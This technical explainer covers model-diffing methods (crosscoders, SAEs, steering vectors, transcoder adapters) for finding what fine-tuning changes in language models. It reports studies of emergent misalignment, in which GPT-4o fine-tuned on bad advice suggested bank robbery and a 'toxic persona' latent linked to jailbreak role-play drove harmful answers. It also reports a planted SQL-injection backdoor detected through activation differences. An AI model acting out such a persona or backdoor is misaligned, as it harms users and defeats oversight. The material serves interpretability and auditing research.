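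In the second mechanism, latent decoupling, a latent looks exclusive to the chat model because other latents reconstruct the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has one direction in both models but is present on different, overlapping sets of tokens. The crosscoder can represent it with three latents or with two:

| Where the concept is present | Active latents, three-latent solution | Active latents, two-latent solution |
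|---|---|---|
| Both models | Shared | Chat-only and base-only |
| Chat model only | Chat-only | Chat-only |
| Base model only | Base-only | Base-only |

The three-latent solution is easier to interpret, because each latent's label is correct wherever it fires. In the two-latent solution, the "chat-only" latent also fires on tokens where the base model has the concept. But both solutions have exactly the same loss. On a token where both models have the concept at strength 1 and the decoder vectors have length 1, the shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the loss, and the two exclusive latents add 1 + 1 = 2. A shared latent doesn't lower the loss even if the concept always occurs in both models at once, so a pair of exclusive latents doesn't prove that anything has changed.

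Minder and colleagues found signs of both mechanisms in their own crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and in the one from Kissane and colleagues. They used latent scaling, which measures how strongly a latent's chat direction appears in each model. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their own crosscoder with the usual penalty, many appeared in the base model's reconstruction about as strongly as shared latents did. They also found pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine of 1. The latents most affected by the two mechanisms were markedly harder to interpret.

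aranguri's nearest-neighbour comparison of decoder vectors fits this finding. In a standard crosscoder, the chat vectors of chat-exclusive latents had closer matches among the base vectors of other latents than the chat vectors of shared latents did, once each shared latent's own base vector was left aside. Many exclusive latents thus seem to have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary.

### What BatchTopK changes

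BatchTopK training acts on both mechanisms. It doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, so nothing pushes a useful base vector to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so the two solutions in the table are no longer equally sparse. Where both models have the concept, the three-latent solution uses one active latent and the two-latent solution uses two. Training will therefore favor the three-latent solution if the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

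In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents showed almost no complete shrinkage, and their presence in the base reconstruction no longer overlapped with that of shared latents. The relative norms also predicted behaviour better. The researchers took the 3,176 latents that leaned most towards the chat model and split them in half by how extreme their norms were. They added each half's chat contributions separately to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. The half with the more extreme norms closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6 percent for the other half. With the usual penalty, the more extreme half did no better than the other and sometimes did worse.

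But even with BatchTopK, a chat-only latent may be part of a concept the base model already had, as in the three-latent solution. For example, one chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder fires on requests for harmful instructions, but the crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created that concept. Latent scaling cannot show this either, because it tests the base model only on tokens where the latent fires.

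A next step is to look for older latents that write in the same direction. aranguri tried this with chat-exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder, examining the latents with the five closest base decoder vectors, but could not interpret the results. That crosscoder used the usual penalty, so this might work better with BatchTopK.

Minder and colleagues also tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, to remove the advantage shared latents have in the selection. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents truly specific to the chat model.

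### When a difference in firing stays hidden

So far, the differences in firing have produced extra latents, which a reviewer would at least notice. Whether a latent splits depends on how often the models differ. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose models A and B have the same feature with the same direction, always at strength 1 when it is present. All decoder vectors have length 1, and the penalty weight is 0.1. On a token where only B has the feature, a shared latent that fires at strength $f$ has the loss

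$$(0-f)^2 + (1-f)^2 + 0.1 \cdot 2f = 2f^2 - 1.8f + 1.$$

The first term is the error in A, where the latent adds something that is not there. The second is the error in B, where it adds too little. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.595 at $f = 0.45$. A latent exclusive to B has the loss $(1-f)^2 + 0.1f$, which reaches its minimum of 0.0975 at $f = 0.95$.

| Which model has the feature | Loss with one shared latent | Loss with one exclusive latent per model |
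|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Only B | 0.595 | 0.0975 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the feature therefore saves 0.595 − 0.0975 ≈ 0.50 on each token where only B has it, and nothing on the others. Keeping the shared latent and adding one that fires only where B alone has the feature would save the same amount, and both options add one latent to the dictionary.

An ordinary encoder can compute the compromise. If $a$ and $b$ are the feature's strengths in the two models, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + 0.5b - 0.05)$ gives 0.95 when both models have the feature, 0.45 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. It also gives 0.45 when both have it at strength 0.5, so we can't identify the compromise from the latent's value.

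The extra latent takes up a place in the dictionary that could be used for something else. Suppose the feature occurs on 1,000 of every million tokens in both models, and on another 50, from harmful requests, only in B. A split would reduce the loss by 50 × 0.4975, or about 25, per million tokens. Now take an unrelated feature that both models have but the dictionary does not yet represent. A latent for it would reduce the loss from 2 to 0.195 on each token where it occurs, a reduction of 1.805. If the unrelated feature occurs on just 14 tokens per million, its latent would reduce the total loss slightly more than the split would. In general, the split reduces the loss more only if tokens where the firing differs are at least 3.6 times as common as tokens with the best unrepresented feature.

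There will usually be many such competitors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues state that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near representing everything in the model. In the colour experiment, by contrast, the crosscoder trained only on passages leading up to the two colour words, so the difference between the models could affect much of the text, and splitting the concept would have been worthwhile.

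The competition remains under BatchTopK. Without the penalty, the shared latent's best value on a token where only B has the feature is 0.5, and the loss is 0.5 rather than zero. A split saves 0.5 per token and a latent for an unrelated common feature saves 2, so the required ratio rises from 3.6 to 4. Latents also compete for a limited number of active places in each batch of tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that in narrow fine-tuning, these places consistently go to shared latents, and training rarely selects features specific to the fine-tuned model.

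A difference that doesn't get its own latent remains as reconstruction error. On each of the 50 tokens, the squared error is 0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.51. Suppose each model has 100 features active per token, at right angles to each other and at strength 1, and the crosscoder leaves 22 percent of the squared length unexplained, as Kissane and colleagues' did. The squared error then totals 44 per token across the two models. The difference contributes about one percent of the error on the 50 tokens and less than a millionth of the error over all the text.

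The tied crosscoder avoids the competition for places because every concept already has separate base and chat values. With $\eta$ = 2 and the same numbers as before, the loss on a token where only B has the feature is 0.19 if B's own value fires and 0.595 if the shared value does. The tied crosscoder can reach the lower loss however rare such tokens are. But the encoder for B's value still has to learn from those tokens alone, so in practice a very rare difference may not give it enough examples.

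Another approach is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. A feature with the same strength and direction in both models then cancels out and doesn't take up a latent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared this approach with crosscoders on models with a planted backdoor, which made them write code vulnerable to SQL injection when a year-based trigger was present. SAEs trained on the difference isolated the backdoor-related features significantly better. This is what the calculation would predict for a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, although a planted backdoor may change the activations more sharply than ordinary chat training does.

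## Toxicity directions in GPT-2 and GPT-4o

The tied crosscoder shows differences in firing only indirectly, but two studies of toxicity each measured firing separately in a model before and after further training. In GPT-2, preference training made the directions that promote toxic words fire less. These directions are single weight vectors, so the result applies to dictionary latents only by analogy. In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on bad advice made an existing SAE latent for toxic characters fire more.

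### Preference training in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. A neuron works much like a latent. It has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, which sets how strongly it fires, and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

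Here $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations. The classifier's weights define a toxicity direction, and the researchers selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. One of these, in layer 19, raises the model's scores for swear words and insults. Subtracting this vector from the last layer's activations lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

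They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia text. DPO makes the preferred continuation in each pair more likely relative to the other, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The toxicity score fell to 0.208.

Every parameter, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its previous value. Yet these neurons fired less on the test prompts. Since their key vectors had barely changed, the cause had to be the activations that reached them. Lee and colleagues found that the earlier layers had learned to add a fairly constant offset, which moved the activations away from the toxic key vectors.

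The offset came from small changes to many earlier value vectors. Most of these vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. Multiplying the change in a value vector by this negative activation reverses the change's direction, so it adds to the offset.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a toxic neuron has a key vector of length 1, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the unit vector in the opposite direction. Training adds $-0.01\,\mathbf{u}$ to the value vectors of 2,000 earlier neurons, each of length 1, so each vector's cosine similarity with its original is at least 0.9999. If each of these neurons has an activation of −0.1, its contribution changes by (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 0.001 along $\mathbf{u}$, and together the changes add $2\mathbf{u}$.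 This lowers a token's dot product with the toxic key vector from 1.5 to −0.5, so the toxic neuron's activation after GELU falls from 1.40 to −0.15. The neuron no longer promotes toxic words on this token, although comparing the weights before and after training would show almost no change.

Lee and colleagues also restored the toxicity in the DPO model by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original 0.453, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The value vectors thus still promote toxic text in the trained model whenever their neurons fire strongly enough.

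The researchers attribute this result to larger key vectors enlarging the region of activations that trigger the neurons, but the region grows only where a negative bias had kept a neuron inactive. Multiplying a key vector by 10 doesn't change the sign of any dot product, so without bias terms, which their formulas leave out, the neurons are positively active in the same region as before, only more strongly.

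### How much the toxic neurons explain

Restoring toxicity through seven neurons does not prove that their lower activity caused the reduction, because a tenfold increase may do far more than undo a modest drop. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If the drop in these neurons' activity explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO.

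| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only the 256 neurons changed | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

(The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because the two studies used different scoring tools.)

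Even in GPT-2, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction. The value vectors again barely changed, with a cosine of 0.99 in all four models, but activations shifted throughout the network. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons began to write less along the toxicity direction and the rest began to write more, with a net reduction overall. Many of the neurons that contributed to the reduction have value vectors that point away from toxicity, and their activations rose.

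When Yang and colleagues set all the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO to their post-DPO activations, the toxicity score fell to 0.139 in GPT-2, well below what DPO achieved, and came close to the DPO result in Llama and Gemma. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the set leaves out every neuron whose change increased toxicity by their measure.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it uses nothing from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, raising or lowering each one depending on which would write less toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. Still, the experiment shows that many very small changes in activations can together have a large effect on behaviour, even when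 every direction stays fixed.

Both studies found that the directions survived and the activations changed, but they differ on which neurons matter. On Yang and colleagues' account, the change is harder for a reviewer to spot, because a change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons may not stand out in any of them. In Llama, the average neuron's activation shifted by only 0.66 percent. A dictionary for the residual stream has an advantage here because the residual stream sums the neurons' outputs. In the example above, a latent along $\mathbf{u}$ would register the whole offset of 2.

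### Ranking GPT-4o's latents by activation increase

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a dictionary in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in one of eight fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

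The researchers trained a single SAE with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any token. It learned from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model on pre-training text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They then applied this SAE, unchanged, to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning. For each latent $j$ they computed the increase in average activation,

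$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(\mathbf{a}^{\text{after}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(\mathbf{a}^{\text{before}})\big],$$

over the tokens of 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. The search then went as follows:

1. They averaged $\Delta_j$ over nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and one for each field of advice, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
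3. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that then controlled misalignment most strongly.

A latent's number is its rank in the first step, which ordered all 2.1 million latents by the size of their increase. Latent #10 controlled misalignment the most. The other nine had ranks between 31 and 573, so the size of a latent's increase was at best a rough predictor of how much it controlled misalignment. Several of the nine represent sarcasm or satire.

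In pre-training text, latent #10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it fires on attempts to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the toxic persona latent.

### Steering the toxic persona latent

Adding the latent's decoder vector to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain. Subtracting the vector from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in the latent's average activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison.

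A test that compares directions would have classified this latent as shared, because an SAE has only one decoder vector per latent. A reviewer who excluded shared latents would have discarded the one that most strongly controlled the new behaviour.

Wang and colleagues did not train a crosscoder on the same two models. A crosscoder might have given the latent a decoder vector of a different length for each model, but the relative norms close to 0.5 in *Delta-Crosscoder* give some reason to doubt that training one would have helped.

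Steering the original model also shows that GPT-4o's later layers could already turn this direction into misaligned answers before the narrow fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mainly changed when the latent fires. It may also have changed how strongly the later layers respond. The steering tests can't rule this out, because the researchers added the vector to the original model and subtracted it from the fine-tuned ones, and so didn't compare its effect at equal strength. If fine-tuning had doubled the latent's activation and also made the later layers respond one and a half times as strongly, the latent's effect would have tripled, and both tests could have come out the same way.

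Wang and colleagues also looked at why training would make the latent fire more. When they added its decoder vector to the original model, the model got better at predicting all the fine-tuning datasets of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones. A model can therefore fit bad advice by strengthening a character it already represents, without learning a new concept.

The latent's activation and the model's misalignment did not change together. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5 percent incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent incorrect data for health advice and 75 percent for code. Further training on correct health advice reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.5 percent, but the latent's activation did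 not return to its original level.

This is encouraging because a change in firing can warn a reviewer before the usual behavioural test does. It also means that a higher average activation doesn't prove that behaviour has changed.

Wang and colleagues point out that the 44 prompts gave their search a large advantage, because they already knew what the fine-tuned models would do wrong and had questions that brought it out. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read descriptions of the top hundred could have noticed all four, though two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

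That removes the prompts from only the first step. Choosing among the candidates by steering still requires measuring a behaviour, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to do this when the behaviour is unknown. They add that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and that longer training may require tools such as crosscoders.

### Four open-weight models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using published SAEs. It compared a version of the model trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a version trained on sound advice in the same field, rather than comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Changes in latents that come merely from seeing more medical text, for example, should then cancel out.

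The results resembled those for GPT-4o. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role play fired more in the misaligned versions, and latents for refusal, crisis response and the assistant's identity fired less. The researchers selected 126 latents by their descriptions from the 200 largest shifts in each field and steered aligned models with them, and 25 produced misalignment. The strongest, a latent for a harmful jailbreak character in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

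The rank of a latent's activation shift did not correlate consistently with its steering effect across the models. As a baseline, the researchers steered three of the models, each with 50 random latents from the same lists of large shifts. These latents almost never produced coherent misalignment, with average rates of at most 0.2 percent, while the latents chosen by description averaged between 2.2 and 4.6 percent. Most latents with large shifts therefore have little to do with the new behaviour. Ranking shortens the search, but researchers still have to read and steer the candidates.

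Steering could also suppress misalignment. Subtracting one latent from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced it to about 1 percent in all three fields. But the latents that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across fields. A latent that can produce a behaviour is not always the one a fine-tuned model relies on, which is a reason to steer both models, as Wang and colleagues did.

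Latents that had become less active also affected misalignment, and searching only for increases in activity would have missed them. In Llama, adding back one of these latents, which represents the assistant's statements about its role, cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

In another experiment, latents became more active without much change in the model's behaviour. For each of 23 latents that could induce misalignment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the latent most. The latent's average activation rose in 21 cases, and in eight of those it rose enough to enter the top 200. But training on the raw documents did not produce coherent misalignment.

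They then cleaned up documents for three of the latents and paired them with suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced 10.4 percent misalignment, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent answers. The human-written documents may have activated the latents too weakly or in the wrong contexts, and an average over all tokens cannot distinguish these possibilities.

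### What a fixed dictionary can miss

The ranking procedure assumes that an SAE fitted to the old model still describes the new one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* gives evidence for and against this assumption. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared the model's activations before and after, both directly and through a frozen SAE. The table gives the cosines at layer 22 after 2,000 training examples.

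| Training task | Cosine of the activations | Cosine of the SAE's latent values |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Fine-tuning can replace several features in an activation even when the cosine between the old and new activations is as high as 0.96. Suppose an activation consists of 100 features of equal strength at right angles to one another, and fine-tuning replaces four of them with four new ones, also at right angles to the rest. The cosine between the old and new activations is then 96/100 = 0.96. Four new features on a token may be enough to change the model's behaviour.

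If the SAE had a latent for each of these features, however, the cosine of its latent values would also be 0.96, so the much larger drop needs another explanation. Most of the activation may be a constant part that the SAE subtracts before it encodes the rest. If that part makes up 91 percent of the squared length and the remainder has a cosine of 0.557 between the two models, the whole has a cosine of 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.557 ≈ 0.96. In that case, the drop in the latents' cosine reflects a real change that barely affects the raw cosine.

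The other possibility is that the SAE fits the fine-tuned activations badly and its latent values are misleading. Freezing the SAE does not rule this out, although the paper argues that any change in the latent values must be genuine because the SAE is frozen. A frozen SAE can still misrepresent activations unlike those it was trained on. Comparing reconstruction errors would help decide between the two possibilities, but the study's procedure does not include this comparison.

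A dictionary that fits the fine-tuned model poorly could also distort a ranking of latents by average activation, though none of these studies measured how often this happens. For example, suppose fine-tuning creates a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary but has a cosine of 0.3 with an old latent's encoder vector. If that vector has length 1, the new feature at strength 10 raises the latent's input by 3. The latent may then fire even though the concept it used to represent is absent.

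The second way depends on the limit of 64 active latents per token in the SAE for GPT-4o. If fine-tuning weakens the latent that ranked 40th on a token, the latent in 65th place moves up and becomes active. The newly active latent's average activation rises although its own input has not changed.

Steering makes the second explanation unlikely for the toxic persona latent, because a latent that merely filled a vacant place would not be expected to control misalignment. The first explanation is harder to exclude. If the latent's decoder vector also overlaps with the new direction, subtracting it removes part of the new feature too. At a cosine of 0.3, subtracting 10 units of the decoder vector removes 3 units along the new direction. Suppression in the misaligned model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the old feature, rather than the new one, was active. The effect in the original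 model, which lacks the new feature, shows only that the old direction can produce the behaviour. Applying one SAE to two models is still a useful general check if the researcher also compares how well it fits each.

A new feature can also leave the ranking unchanged. If it does not raise any latent's input enough to make the latent fire, it ends up in the reconstruction error. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only existing features that fine-tuning has amplified or suppressed, and they suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. That these searches found old features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created no new ones.

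In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, in addition to any shift towards a darker one. They had several models answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 73 percent of its answers, up from 19 percent. They also recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in response to 1,000 descriptions of characters. The activations varied along fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code.

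The evidence is preliminary because GPT-4o's share of extreme answers also rose to 48 percent after training on secure code, and the activation study covers only one training run for each kind of code. But the differences in Qwen were clearest in the final layers, and the SAE that Wang and colleagues used reads only the middle layer. If something similar happens in GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent could show when the character becomes active without showing everything the later layers do with it. A backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of a change at that later stage, because its effect differs between the base model and a version trained to reason.

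## A backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning version

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, added the same vector to a base model and to a reasoning model trained from it. The reasoning model then interrupted itself and reconsidered its work far more often, but the base model did not. This is the clearest case so far of one direction having different effects in two models. The vector comes from averaged activations rather than a dictionary, so the result applies to latents only by analogy.

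A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as the step at which a model abandons its current approach and explores another. For example, a model looking for the shortest path along the edges of a cube may start by treating the corners as a graph, then write "Wait" and turn to the cube's geometry. Venhoff and colleagues compared five DeepSeek reasoning models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models backtracked more and wrote about twice as many sentences per answer (27.6 against 14.4). Adding or subtracting a steering vector made reasoning models backtrack more or less often, but they did not try this on base models.

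Ward and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model.

### A vector from each model

The procedure had four steps:

1. A Claude model wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, and the reasoning model answered them.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked.
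3. Both Llama models read the same answers, and the researchers recorded each model's residual stream at layer 10 of 32. They used the tokens from 13 to 8 positions before each backtracking event.
4. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average before backtracking.

The result is a difference-of-means vector. For model $m$,

$$\mathbf{v}^m = \boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{\text{all}},$$

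where $\boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{+}$ is the average before backtracking. The second average includes the backtracking cases, but this affects only the vector's length. If they make up a share $q$ of the data and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{-}$ is the average of the rest, the difference equals $(1-q)(\boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^m_{-})$.

The window usually covers the start of the sentence before the model backtracks, when "wait" has not yet appeared. The vector may therefore capture something that leads the model to backtrack, not just the backtracking itself. Ward and colleagues found the window by trying many offsets and steering strengths, and vectors from these earlier tokens worked better than those from the backtracking itself.

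They then added each vector to the layer-10 activations of each model while it generated text:

| Source of the vector | Effect in the base model | Effect in the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well in the reasoning model, even though the base-derived vector contains no information from that model's activations. The base-derived vector does depend on text that the reasoning model wrote.

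In the first row of the table, the researchers used exactly the same direction in both models. They also set its strength themselves, so a difference in firing cannot explain the result. In the earlier notation, they compared $J_A\mathbf{d}$ with $J_B\mathbf{d}$, and only the second produced backtracking.

Any such difference in response arises after layer 10, so a crosscoder trained on that layer could not register it.

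### Similar but not identical vectors

The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors have a cosine of about 0.74, which is an angle of about 42 degrees, so only 55 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that both vectors capture the same representation, which the two models use differently, but most shared latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders were more closely aligned.

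This weakens the claim that the two models represent the same concept, but not the comparison in the first row of the table, where both models received the same vector. The reasoning model responds about as strongly to the vector derived from the base model as to its own, which is better evidence that the two models share a representation.

### Counting the word "wait"

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words in an answer that are "wait" or "hmm". They checked this measure against GPT-4o's labels on sentences from the reasoning model. Precision is the share of keyword-flagged sentences that GPT-4o also labelled as backtracking, and recall is the share of sentences GPT-4o labelled as backtracking that the keywords also flagged.

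| Steering strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 48% | 63% |

At the two higher strengths, GPT-4o counted no more than half of the flagged sentences as backtracking. Some of this disagreement arose because GPT-4o misclassified some backtracking sentences under neighbouring categories, such as expressing uncertainty. When the researchers judged the flagged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83 percent. The measure is good enough to show a large increase in the reasoning model.

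Counting "wait" and "hmm" is less suitable for showing that the base model does nothing. The check covered only text from the reasoning model, and a base model might reconsider its work in other words. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that the count would have missed, in which a pretrained Qwen2.5 model returned to an earlier step of a sequence problem under the heading "Reconsider".

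The base model might also respond to the vector internally but be much less likely to write "wait" to begin with. Suppose the vector raises the score of "Wait" by 4 in both models. If "Wait" starts 3 points behind the leading token in the reasoning model, it now leads by 1. If it starts 12 points behind in the base model, it is still 8 behind, and its probability is about 0.03 percent of the leader's. The keyword count would then show a large effect in the reasoning model and none in the base model, even though the later layers responded identically.

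Ward and colleagues report how often the words appear, not how much the vector changes their scores, so their experiment cannot rule this out. A reviewer would still want to know about such a case, because a familiar direction now triggers behaviour that it did not trigger before. But the change would be in how likely the model already was to write a word, while the latent's causal role, measured as a change in scores, would be the same.

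### What the vector does in the reasoning model

A steering vector could make a model output "wait" by directly raising that word's score. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector inserted at layer 10 also reaches this step directly and can raise a word's score without being processed by the layers in between. The logit lens estimates this direct effect by multiplying the vector by the final matrix.

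The logit lens, using either model's final matrix, shows no significant boost from the base-derived vector to tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers promote such words directly but steer less effectively. The layers after layer 10 must therefore turn the base-derived vector into backtracking, and these are the layers where the two models can differ.

Ward and colleagues also compared the vector with five other interventions in the reasoning model. They added the average activation, random noise, a multiple of each activation, a vector for deductive steps, and a vector for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector made the model write "wait" clearly more often than any of these did. But random noise also had a noticeable effect, and the steered text remained coherent. The reasoning model may generally tend to reconsider when something disturbs its activations, in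 which case part of the vector's effect is not specific to its direction. They left this question for later work.

Another difficulty is that the direction is present on many tokens, whether or not the model is about to backtrack. When the researchers measured how far ordinary activations extend along the direction, they found that it and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other. Steering also worked only at moderate strengths, not at small ones. The researchers suspect the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and that it may represent a more abstract concept.

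This weakens the analogy with dictionary latents. A latent in a sparse dictionary fires on few tokens, so a direction that is active almost everywhere might not have its own latent. It could instead be a mixture of several latents, some of which act alike in the two models. Ward and colleagues also report no ablation, so it is unclear how much the reasoning model depends on the direction without intervention. They describe their result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.

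### Transcoder adapters

If fine-tuning taught the later layers a new response to old representations, it should be possible to find the new computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for it in another pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts what an MLP will output from what it receives. A transcoder adapter predicts only how fine-tuning changed that output:

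$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad T(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}.$$

The researchers trained an adapter with 8,192 latents for each of the 28 layers, about 229,000 latents in total. They kept the reasoning model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and replaced each of its MLPs with the base model's MLP plus an adapter. The resulting model wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of its accuracy gain over the base model. Without the adapters, it behaved much like the base model and almost never wrote "wait", so changes to attention and embeddings alone are not enough to produce hesitation.

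Unlike a crosscoder latent, an adapter latent always represents a change in computation, whether the inputs that make it fire are old or new. The researchers traced how much each token and adapter latent contributed to the prediction of "Wait". In their main example, the model had finished a problem with the correct answer, 70, and "Wait" was the most likely next token.

Two groups of latents were mainly responsible. The first contains 4,812 hesitation latents, which promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". The second contains 811 latents that fire on fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. The hesitation latents received some input from the second group and very little from other adapter latents. The rest came from the text through the base model's MLPs. Hu and colleagues conclude that the hesitation latents rely mainly on representations the base model already had, which they say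 supports the earlier finding by Ward and colleagues.

They then removed these latents from the full adapter, or added them to the model that had only base MLPs:

| Adapter latents in the model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except the hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| All except the hesitation and formatting latents | 0.5 |
| None | Near 0 |
| Only the formatting latents | 0.2 |
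| Only the hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Only the hesitation and formatting latents | 8.2 |

The removal results are unsurprising, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected the first group for promoting hesitation words. The last row is more informative because it shows that about 2.4 percent of the adapter latents are enough to cause hesitation in a model that otherwise almost never hesitates. The two groups together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Adding or removing even 50,000 random latents had less effect.

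This favours the interpretation that fine-tuning gave old representations a new effect, since the added latents take as input what the model already computes and output something new. It does not directly confirm Ward and colleagues' result, because the study did not test their direction and the representations pass through attention layers that fine-tuning had also changed.

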